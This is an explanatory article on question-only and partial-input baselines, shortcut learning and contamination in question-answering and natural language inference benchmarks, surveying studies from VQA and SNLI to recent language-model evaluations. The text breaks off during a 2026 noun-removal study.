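# Question-only baselines and shortcut learning in question answering

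## What a question-answering benchmark assumes and how a shortcut breaks it

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. In the benchmarks discussed here, each question comes with a source: a passage of text, a table, an image or a video. The system receives both and returns an answer, and a script compares that answer with the known one. The score is the share of answers that match, and people usually take it as a measure of how well the system reads text or interprets images.

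A high benchmark score is evidence that a system understood the source only if the system needed the source to answer. An easy way to check is to withhold the source, ask the same questions and see how much the score drops. A system scored with some of its input removed is a *partial-input baseline*. A *question-only baseline* receives the question and any answer options, but not the passage, image or video.

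### The formats and what they share

Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) distinguish four answer formats for benchmarks whose source is text in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*. In a fill-in-the-blank (or cloze) item, the question is a sentence with a gap. The Children's Book Test, for example, supplies twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book, the twenty-first with one word missing, and ten candidate words. In span selection, the answer is a stretch of words copied from the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Multiple-choice items list the possible answers, as in RACE, a collection of English exam questions with four options each. In the free-form format, the system writes an answer in its own words.

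In questions about images, a picture replaces the passage. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected three questions for each of about 205,000 photographs and ten human answers for each question. A system's answer earns min(*n*/3, 1) points, where *n* is the number of people who gave that answer, so matching at least three people earns full marks.

All these formats rest on one assumption, which *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) states for text: to answer correctly, a model must combine information from the question and the passage. Some dataset builders tried to enforce this. The CNN dataset of news articles has an anonymous marker in place of every name, so that a model could not answer from what it had memorised about a person. The VQA team told its question writers to ask only questions that require the image. But the scoring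 script gives a correct answer the same credit however the system reached it.

### Ten questions and no photographs

Suppose a benchmark asks ten questions about ten photographs. A model trained on similar questions has learned to answer "white" to questions that begin with "what colour", "2" to those that begin with "how many", and "yes" to those that begin with "is".

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from habit |
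|---|---|---|
| What colour is the plate? | white | white |
| What colour is the van? | white | white |
| What colour is the wall? | white | white |
| What colour is the dog? | brown | white |
| How many people are at the table? | 2 | 2 |
| How many boats are on the lake? | 2 | 2 |
| How many birds are on the wire? | 5 | 2 |
| Is there a clock on the tower? | yes | yes |
| Is the man wearing a hat? | yes | yes |
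| Is the door open? | no | yes |

Following the habits gives seven right answers out of ten without using the photographs. Judging whether 70 percent is high requires a comparison. The *chance level* is the average score from random guessing, which is 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two. Six different answers occur in the table, so a random pick among them would be right one time in six, or about 17 percent. The *majority baseline* is the score from giving every item the most frequent answer, which here is "white" and scores 30 percent. Both figures are far below the 70 percent that the opening words of the question make possible. A system that used the photographs and scored 80 percent would look competent compared with both figures, but it would get only one more question right than the habits do.

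The best score available from the question type alone is Σ *p*(*t*) × max *p*(*a*|*t*), where *p*(*t*) is the share of questions of type *t* and max *p*(*a*|*t*) is the share of that type's most common answer. For the table this is 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.7. Making all answers equally common across the whole benchmark would not fix the problem, because answers could still be skewed within each type. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from the 2015 dataset, where the answer is "yes" for 98 percent of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69 percent of those beginning "Is the man standing".

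The toy numbers are only slightly exaggerated. In the same dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41 percent of questions that start with "What sport is", "2" to 39 percent of those that start with "How many", and "yes" to 87 percent of those that start with "Do you see a". This is because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and hardly anyone asks about a clock tower unless there is one in the picture.

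### Shortcuts

A habit like answering "white" to "what colour" questions is a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives correct answers on a benchmark without the skill the benchmark was meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or merely different conditions. *Shortcut learning* happens when training settles on such a rule.

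Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on them accurately sorted new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all fit the training data equally well, so the network could not determine from that data which one a person had in mind.

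An ordinary test set cannot distinguish these rules either, because it comes from the same distribution as the training set and repeats its regularities. Only an *out-of-distribution test*, whose statistical patterns differ from those of the training set, can separate them. For the ten questions above, new photographs with a blue plate, a red van and a green wall would be enough. A system that relies on the colour habit would get those three questions wrong, while one that uses the photograph would still answer them correctly.

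### The first question-only results

The question-only baseline was part of the VQA dataset from the start. On its open-ended questions, Agrawal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66 percent, and giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.54 percent. Their best network without the image reached 50.39 percent, and the same network with the image reached 57.75 percent. Seeing the image therefore added about seven points on a dataset meant to test understanding of images.

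People scored 83.30 percent with the image and 40.81 percent without it, a drop of over forty points. Without the image, they scored nearly ten points lower than the network, probably because they had only common sense to go on, whereas the network had also trained on how questions in this dataset tend to be answered. The same pattern appears in *DAQUAR*, an earlier and smaller set of questions about images. On that dataset, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports 17.15 percent for a model without images, 19.43 percent for the best model with them, and 7.86 percent for people who had to guess.

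The gap between the two scores can also be small because the full model makes poor use of the image. On VQA's "how many" questions, one of the networks scored 43.78 percent without the image and 40.33 percent with it, while people who had the image scored 86.32 percent. The images plainly contained the answers, but the network could not count the objects in them.

### Natural language inference

In 2018 two groups independently ran the same kind of test on *natural language inference*, a task that much of the later evidence on shortcuts uses. The system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely false, and *neutral* if it might be true. For example, the Stanford dataset, SNLI, includes the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading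 dock." The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is an entailment, the hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she is not taking money for them is a contradiction. The premise corresponds to the source and the hypothesis to the question, so a *hypothesis-only* baseline is the counterpart of a question-only one. It should fail, because nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they have not read.

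In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, representing each sentence only by its words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3 percent. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

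In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used ten datasets to test a neural network given only the hypothesis. It beat the majority baseline on six of them, scoring 69.0 percent on SNLI. On one dataset, which researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published result for systems given both sentences was 80.6 percent. It did no better than the majority baseline on the remaining four of the ten, so the weakness is in particular datasets rather than the task.

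The cues came from how people wrote the sentences. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which made it longer. The worked example in their instructions did several of these things, which probably set the pattern. Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word *w* indicates a label *l* by *p*(*l*|*w*) = count(*w*, *l*)/count(*w*), the share of the hypotheses containing *w* that carry the label. A value near 1 means that the word alone almost determines the label. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67 percent comes from many small cues, and deleting a short list of words would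 not have removed it.

To test how much full systems relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The strongest of three systems scored 86.5 percent on SNLI as a whole, 93.4 on the easy part and 72.7 on the hard part. The drop is large, but 72.7 is still far above the majority baseline, so these systems had also learned something from the premise.

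Later datasets have the same problem. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypotheses written by language models, including GPT-4, contain similar cues, and a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also works well on another's. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top signals of contradiction in SNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) applies an easy/hard split to current language models, but notes that a simple classifier misses some cues and therefore undercounts the items that a shortcut can solve.

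### Two failures that look alike in the score

In every case so far, the question could be answered without the source. A model can also use the source and ignore most of the question. Both shortcuts raise the score, and people often confuse them, but a question-only baseline detects only the first.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) give an example from SQuAD in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* The question is when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. The model they tested returned that date whether it was given the full question or only the word "When". A question-only baseline would not have revealed this shortcut, because without the passage the model would have had no date to return.

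Across SQuAD, the same model had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with only their first four words and 14.9 with only the first. In Kaushik and Lipton's experiments with a different model, a question-only baseline on SQuAD had an F1 of 4.0. Anyone who ran only that baseline would conclude that SQuAD tests reading properly. In the multiple-choice dataset MCTest, where chance is 25 percent, a model scored 34.9 percent with one word of the question and 34.3 percent with all of it. That model was weak to begin with, but it was not using the question to get its score.

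In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested separately how much three models' answers depended on the image and on the full question. For the image, they took 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The simplest model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56 percent of these questions, compared with 42 and 40 percent for two models with an attention mechanism. For the question, they kept the image and cut the question short. After half the words, the three models had already settled on their final answer for 40 to 49 percent of questions. The model whose answers varied least across images also settled early least often, so a model that depended less on the image did not necessarily depend less on the full question.

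They add that this behaviour is in a sense correct. Training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its dataset, and if nearly everyone who asks what covers the ground is looking at snow, "snow" is the right answer to learn.

Shortening questions shows that a model's answer can depend on only some of the words. Attribution, which estimates how much each input word contributed to the output, can show which ones, as Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) did for questions about images, tables and text in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* A large attention weight is poor evidence that the answer depended on a word. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, an attention layer computes a new representation for each position in the input as a weighted sum of information from the positions available to it, and the attention weights are the weights in that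 sum. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the operation as softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*. The layer compares a query vector for one position (*Q*) with a key vector for each available position (*K*), divides the results by the square root of the vector length *d*, converts them into weights, and uses these to sum the value vectors (*V*). The weights are never negative and always sum to one, so, as Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, the layer must assign weight to some position even when no word is relevant. Much of this weight goes to the first token, the first word or word fragment of the input, whatever it is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, find that this pattern is useful because it limits how much the layers mix information across positions. Jain and Wallace (2019),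 in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on a range of language tasks, with models older than today's. They found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different sets of weights could produce the same prediction.

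## Running a question-only baseline on a reading comprehension benchmark

To run a question-only baseline on a text benchmark, a researcher has to decide what to remove, how to remove it, whether to retrain the model on what is left, which model to use and what to compare its score with. These choices can affect the score substantially. On one part of the Children's Book Test, two published question-only scores differ by more than 25 points.

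### Choosing what to remove

Removing the question instead of the passage gives a *passage-only baseline*, which can score well when the passage mentions one name far more often than the others or, as in the Sony Pictures example, contains only one plausible answer. Both baselines keep any answer options. It is worth running both, because a dataset can have shortcuts that only one of them reveals. A researcher can also remove part of the passage, for example everything but the last sentence, to find out how much of it a model uses.

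### Choosing how to remove it

The simplest way to run a question-only baseline is to delete the passage or blank it out. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018), a study of navigation and question answering in virtual buildings, replaced the missing input with zero vectors. The network kept the same architecture and number of parameters, so the baseline and the full model differed only in their input.

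Another way is to pair each question with the wrong passage, such as one from elsewhere in the dataset. This keeps the input's usual length and style. A model trained on such pairs learns to ignore the passage, but a model trained only on correct pairs will search the mismatched passage for the answer and may score lower than it would with no passage. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, considered random passages but left the passage out entirely, which they regard as the stricter setting.

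Some models have to copy their answer from the passage, so without one they would score zero, however predictable the answer was. The usual solution is to fill the passage with random words and scatter the candidate answers among them. But the candidates still give the model information from the original passage, so the score measures how well it can choose among them, which is easier than answering from the question alone.

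### Retraining the model or only testing it

A model retrained without passages can learn whatever patterns link the questions to the answers, so its score reflects the dataset. Removing the passage only at test time, from a model trained on complete items, measures how much that model depends on the passage. This score will often be lower, because the model was not trained to answer without it. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) accordingly treats the retrained system's score as an upper bound on what world knowledge can achieve. A low score from a model that was not retrained is therefore poor evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts.

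Many newer benchmarks consist only of a test set, which leaves no separate data to train on. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use cross-validation instead. They divide the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. The model's improvement over its score before training shows how much it learned from the benchmark's own patterns. Questions that share a passage should go into the same part, because otherwise the model may learn facts about the passage from its training questions.

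Brown and colleagues built the method for image and video benchmarks, and their results on two of these show why training matters. Before training, the small language model Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 percent on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench and 24.2 percent on MMStar, so the two benchmarks looked equally resistant to shortcuts. After training, it scored 39.1 percent on VSI-Bench but only 29.5 percent on MMStar.

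Researchers now often prompt a large language model to guess the answer from the question alone, instead of training a baseline model. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests six models this way on questions about documents, and estimates how many correct guesses come from chance and how many from memorised facts.

### Choosing the model and the comparison scores

The baseline should use the strongest model available, because its score is only a lower bound on how well a model can do without the passage. If a small network fails, a larger one may still succeed.

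A report of the question-only score should include at least three others: chance, the majority answer and the same model's score with the full input. Chance and majority scores alone are not enough to show how much the full model gains from the rest of its input. On one set of questions about virtual buildings, Thomason and colleagues found that the majority answer scored 19.8 percent, the model given only the question scored 48.8 percent, and the full model scored 64.0 percent. About two thirds of the full model's gain over the majority answer therefore needed no vision.

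Simple rules are useful extra comparisons if they use only what the baseline can see. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, which introduced the Children's Book Test, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) tried two such rules on questions with a missing name. Choosing the candidate most common in the training books scored 12.0 percent, and choosing the one most common in the passage scored 33.5 percent. A question-only model should beat 12.0 percent, and a passage-only model has to beat 33.5 percent before its score suggests that it does more than count how often each candidate appears.

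### Kaushik and Lipton's five datasets

Kaushik and Lipton ran both baselines on five datasets in 2018, when papers on reading comprehension seldom reported either. Besides SQuAD and the Children's Book Test, they used CNN, Who-did-What and bAbI. In CNN, the question is a news article's highlight with one name missing. In Who-did-What, it is a news article's first sentence with a person's name missing, and the passage is another article about the same events. bAbI is a set of 20 artificial tasks generated from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words.

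They used three architectures. For bAbI and the Children's Book Test, they used a key-value memory network, which stores pieces of the passage and looks up those that match the question. For CNN, Who-did-What and the name and noun questions of the Children's Book Test, they used a gated attention reader, which reads the passage several times. For SQuAD, they used QANet, then among the best systems on that dataset.

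Kaushik and Lipton (2018) corrupted the data instead of changing each model's architecture. To make the passage-only version, they assigned questions at random and kept each passage with its correct answer. To make the question-only version, they randomised the passage. Where the model had to select its answer from the passage, they placed the candidate answers at random positions in gibberish. For SQuAD, the candidates were the answers to all the questions about that passage, in random order, with random words between them.

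On bAbI task 18, the question-only model scored 91 percent and the full model 93 percent. Such a small gap was an exception. On task 1, for example, the scores were 18 and 100 percent. The passage-only model did better overall than the question-only model, scoring 50 percent or more on 14 of the 20 tasks and matching the full model on task 13 (94 percent) and task 20 (100 percent). The table gives the main results on the other four datasets. The chance levels in the table follow from the number of candidates, which is ten in the Children's Book Test and averages about 26 in CNN and 3.5 in Who-did-What.

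| Dataset | Model | Chance (%) | Question-only (%) | Passage-only (%) | Full input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated attention reader | 10 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 74.9 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Gated attention reader | 10 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 70.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 10 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 52.5 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 10 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
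| CNN | Gated attention reader | about 4 | 25.6 | 38.3 | 77.8 |
| Who-did-What, strict version | Gated attention reader | about 29 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed version | Gated attention reader | about 29 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 69.1 |
| SQuAD, exact match | QANet | near 0 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 70.7 |

On the name questions, the question-only reader beat 16 of the 17 models that Hill and colleagues had tested, many of which were given the passage. On verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the passage than with it. The sentence around a gap usually narrows down the preposition, so the passage adds little. People scored 67.6 percent on prepositions without the passage and 70.8 percent with it. On names, the passage raised their score from 52.0 to 81.6 percent.

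SQuAD's question-only score is so low partly because of its format. A passage of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible spans, or 7,260 for a 120-word passage, and exact match requires both the first and last words to be right. A gibberish passage has no real sentences to show where an answer begins or ends. Multiple-choice and cloze models only have to pick from a short list, so a vague association between question and answer can be enough. So a score near zero on SQuAD is good evidence only that the model needs a passage.

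### The retained share

Raw scores are hard to compare across datasets with different chance levels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* uses a measure that corrects for this, the *retained share*, which is the part of a system's above-chance score that survives when input is removed:

R = 100 × (*s*_partial − *c*) / (*s*_full − *c*)

Here *s*_partial is the score on the reduced input, *s*_full the score on the full input and *c* the chance level, all in percent. A value of 100 means that removing the input cost nothing, and 0 means that the score fell to chance. For the name questions of the Children's Book Test, there are ten candidates, so *c* is 10, and R = 100 × (50.6 − 10) / (74.9 − 10) = 100 × 40.6 / 64.9, or about 63 percent. Dividing the raw scores would give 68 percent, which counts lucky guesses as retained skill. (Kaushik and Lipton's own table lists the drop on these questions as 17.5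 points, but their two scores are 24.3 points apart.)

R can exceed 100, and on the verb questions it is about 108. The shares for two baselines also need not add up to 100. On the name questions, the passage-only model retains 47 percent and the question-only model 63 percent, for a total of 110. A model may be able to answer the same question from either part.

The correction also weakens the evidence for one of the paper's explanations. Kaushik and Lipton suggest that the question-only model did worse on CNN than on Who-did-What because CNN replaces names with anonymous markers. This is plausible, because a model that has seen a well-known politician's name in training can guess it when a question mentions a parliament, but it can't learn such an association for a marker that changes from article to article. However, Who-did-What also has far fewer candidates to guess from. As a retained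 share, the question-only score is about 29 percent on CNN, 34 percent on the strict version of Who-did-What and 53 percent on the relaxed one, so the advantage on the strict version nearly disappears.

A model can also lose accuracy because the damaged input pushes it towards one answer. When *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* removed all nouns from natural language inference items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, gave the same label to 87 percent of the MultiNLI items, and its retained share was only 22 percent. Subtracting each label's average score over all items from its score on each item, then choosing the highest, raised the retained share to 49 percent. This correction needs the model's answer scores but not the correct labels.

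### Shortened questions with BERT

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the passage-only test with BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained a separate model on each of five span-selection datasets with complete questions, then shortened the questions at test time without retraining and measured performance by F1.

| Dataset | No question | First word | First half | Full question |
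|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

On Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, keeping only the first word of each question was enough to reach 68 percent of the full score. Much of that score doesn't require a language model. A rule that answered "who" questions with the first person named in the passage, "when" questions with the first date, and so on, had an F1 of 35.9 on the same dataset.

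SQuAD 2.0 is the exception, because the model's score rose when the last remaining word of the question was removed. The dataset includes questions that the passage cannot answer, and the correct response to those is to say so. The model gave this response more often when the question was empty, which earned it credit on the unanswerable questions. It is therefore best to report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately on any dataset that has both.

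Sen and Saffari also shuffled the sentences in each passage. The SQuAD score fell only from 75.6 to 70.5, but on TriviaQA, whose passages are much longer, it fell from 58.7 to 38.7. In another test, they replaced the answers to 90 percent of the answerable training questions with random strings from the passage. The SQuAD model still had an F1 of 32.1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training, and they conclude that some test items must be trivial. This is their weakest evidence, since BERT could still learn from thousands of correct training examples.

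Negating the questions, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't", left four of the five models with between 48 and 94 percent of their score for the original, now wrong, answers. The SQuAD 2.0 model almost never gave the original answer, but it had probably learned another shortcut. In its training data, 85 percent of the questions with "n't" and 89 percent of those with "never" were unanswerable.

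### Multiple-choice exams without the passage

Reading exams for people have the same weakness. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) retrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on RACE and their own dataset, OneStopQA, with the passages removed. Liusie and colleagues did the same with the ELECTRA model on RACE++, an extension of RACE; COSMOSQA, which tests common sense; and ReClor, which tests logical reasoning. Every question has four options, so chance is 25 percent. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to their scores.

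| Dataset | Model | No passage (%) | Full input (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStopQA | RoBERTa | 37.2 | 86.0 | 20 |
| RACE | RoBERTa | 47.1 | 82.9 | 38 |
| RACE++ | ELECTRA | 57.3 | 85.0 | 54 |
| ReClor | ELECTRA | 51.8 | 69.8 | 60 |
| COSMOSQA | ELECTRA | 68.5 | 84.5 | 73 |

OneStopQA's answers were the hardest to guess without the passage because its writers planned the wrong options. One reflects a misreading of the relevant part of the passage, another draws on a different part, and the third sounds plausible but has no support in the text. The answers were easier to guess without the question. Given only the passage and the options, RoBERTa scored 68.8 percent on OneStopQA and 60.8 percent on RACE. The correct option in OneStopQA always follows from the passage, so a model can look for the option that the passage supports.

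People can also guess answers without the passage, but they guess differently from the model. Paid volunteers scored about 39 percent on RACE and 32 percent on OneStopQA this way, less than RoBERTa on both. The people and the model both guessed correctly on only 18 percent of the RACE questions. Berzak and colleagues think the model had picked up statistical regularities in the training questions that a person would not notice.

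Some of the guessing reflects general knowledge rather than patterns specific to one dataset. The ELECTRA model trained on RACE++ without passages scored 54.0 percent on COSMOSQA, also without passages. It scored only 34.8 percent on ReClor, so this ability does not transfer to every dataset.

A no-passage model can also help an exam writer find individual questions that are answerable without the passage. Liusie and colleagues take the probabilities *p*(*y*) that the model assigns to the options, compute their entropy *H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), and convert this into an *effective number of options*, 2^*H*. This number is 4 if all four options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. For example, one RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and a reader can rule out "David" without the passage. Three graduate students who answered without passages got 92 percent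 right on the 100 questions with the lowest effective number of options and 32 percent on the 100 with the highest.

In an unusual version of the test, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, removed or scrambled text during training and then tested BERT on complete items. The scores show how much a model can learn from incomplete examples, which is not quite the same as how well it can answer without the passage. On DREAM, a set of exam questions about dialogues, BERT scored 62.2 percent after training without questions and 62.8 percent after normal training. On MCScript, a set of stories about everyday activities with questions, it scored 86.5 percent after training on passages with shuffled words and 87.7 percent after normal training.

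### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to use a weak baseline model. On the verb questions of the Children's Book Test, Kaushik and Lipton's memory network scored 55.7 percent without the passage. Three years earlier, Hill and colleagues had reported 81.3 percent for a recurrent language model that used only the sentence with the gap. On prepositions, the two scores were 56.9 and 80.2 percent. Someone who knew only the lower scores would think that a model scoring 75 percent with the passage was making good use of it, even though a model without the passage had already scored higher.

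Leaving out the chance level distorts comparisons between datasets. Si and colleagues' BERT, trained without passages, scored 76.8 percent on MCScript and 51.5 percent on the high-school part of RACE. MCScript has two options per question and RACE has four, so the scores are 26.8 and 26.5 points above chance. Without the chance levels, MCScript would seem to have a much worse problem.

The full model can also be too weak for the comparison to mean anything. Kaushik and Lipton report that some models do about as well on the Children's Book Test with only the last sentence of the passage as with all twenty. On name questions, the memory network behind this finding scored 22.8 percent with one sentence and 22.6 percent with twenty. Choosing the most frequent candidate in the passage scores 33.5 percent, so this network was hardly using the passage. In the same paper, a gated attention reader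 gained 24 points from the passage on the same questions. On bAbI task 3, the passage-only model scored 60 percent and the full model 39 percent, which mainly shows that the full model had not learned the task. When the full score is close to chance, the retained share is also unstable, because its denominator is small and a difference of a point or two can change the result a great deal.

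## Separating shortcuts from prior knowledge in large language models

Kaushik and Lipton's question-only models learned almost everything from the benchmark's own training questions, so any correct answer they gave without the passage had to be explained by the dataset. A large language model is usually not deliberately trained on the benchmark, but it is trained on a large part of the web. Its question-only score therefore depends on both its prior knowledge and the dataset, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the score alone.

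### Three explanations for a correct answer

A language model can answer correctly without the source because it knows the fact (parametric knowledge), because it saw the benchmark item in training (contamination), or because cues in the wording reveal the answer. Anyone repairing a benchmark needs to know which explanation applies, because writing new questions in the same style removes contamination but leaves the cues, while a model can still answer reworded questions from what it knows, even if the cues are gone.

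Papers often do not separate shortcuts from prior knowledge. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* introduces MADQA, a set of questions about a large collection of PDFs. Six models answered between 9 and 15 percent of the test questions without the documents. Lucky guesses on yes/no and two-option questions account for about 3 points, and the paper attributes the remaining 8 or so to contamination. But one of its examples asks who was the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014. Annotators wrote the questions specifically for this benchmark, so GPT-5 more likely knew the name than remembered the question.

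*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compares two models on 3,869 questions without letting them search for evidence. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65 percent and Qwen3-32B on 18.58 percent. The paper infers that DeepSeek's training data overlaps substantially with the benchmarks, but a model that simply knew more facts would produce the same gap. The figures are still a good reason for the paper's choice of Qwen3-32B for its search experiment, though that model also answers nearly a fifth of the questions from memory.

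The prompt affects the score too. The MADQA prompt told models to guess even when unsure, which suits an estimate of everything a model can get right without the source. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, used the models' answers to decide which questions to delete, and lucky guesses would have misled that decision. It therefore told three models to abstain if they were not confident, and deleted a question only if at least two answered it correctly. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8 percent.

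### A test for each explanation

The usual test for cues in the wording is a simple classifier trained on the questions alone, like the one Gururangan and colleagues used. It has no information about the world beyond its training questions, so if it beats the majority baseline, the wording predicts the answers. Failure to beat the baseline is weaker evidence that the wording has no cues, because the classifier misses some.

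The most direct test for contamination is to search the training data, where it is public. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of text. They cut each benchmark entry into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80 percent of the strings occurred in the corpus. They searched DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus, and found that 40.1 percent of their SQuAD sample was dirty, as was 27.7 percent of their sample from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

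Those two figures measure different things, because Xu and colleagues searched for the questions in MMLU but for the passages in reading comprehension benchmarks. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which a web corpus is likely to contain anyway, so the 40.1 percent is not evidence that a model has seen SQuAD's questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the developers of a family of open models, avoids this ambiguity by splitting each item into question, answer and passage. A match on the question alone therefore gets a lower score than a match on every part. Its search, like that of Xu and colleagues, would still miss a paraphrased item.

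Most leading models have secret training data, so researchers can only test indirectly whether a model has already seen the questions. One test is to reword the questions and measure how far accuracy falls. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports drops of 19.8 points on MMLU's law and ethics questions but only 2.1 on history, and treats the large drops as a sign of contamination. Accuracy could also have fallen because rewording made some questions harder or removed cues. Another test looks for items to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. According to the survey of earlier work in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), this signal can be weak in modern models, and small changes in wording can change the result.

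A model's output occasionally reveals that test items were in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models without later training to follow instructions) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep generating text after their answer. It counted a test item as leaked only if a model wrote out the full question, any options or passage, and the correct answer without having been shown them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while the other three models reproduced none of it. The four models reproduced between 1.9 and 3.3 percent of DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark.

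Counting every leaked item as wrong cuts ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6 to 14.2 percent. The lower figure underestimates the model's ability, since it could probably have answered some of those questions without the leak. A model may also have been trained on test questions even if it doesn't recite them.

Items written after a model's training data was collected rule out contamination, but the model may still answer them from prior knowledge. *OKBench* (2025) generates multiple-choice questions from recent news. Even small models scored above the 25 percent chance level without the article, because a story such as an election may have been in the news for months. New items are most informative when they come in two sets that differ only in whether they contain cues.

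### Removing the nouns from MultiNLI and ANLI

The most thorough attempt to separate shortcuts from prior knowledge concerns natural language inference. Two earlier studies, *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) and *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), deleted all words of one class, such as nouns, from the premise and the hypothesis. RoBERTa, trained on complete MultiNLI items, labelled 72.8 percent of items correctly when the nouns were removed, compared with 87.9 percent when they were present. Human readers found many of the altered items difficult or impossible to label.

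Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who worked on both studies, returned to the question in November 2026 with *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They tested eight large language models to find out whether a model that still performs well after this treatment has memorised the item or is using cues in the remaining words. Four of the models were open (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and they accessed the other four only through a provider (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). Seven models answered directly with one word, but Grok 4.7 cannot run without reasoning first.

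Besides MultiNLI, they used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool strong models, which left fewer cues to exploit. When nouns were removed, the systems that answered directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68 percent on MultiNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70 percent with 32 billion.

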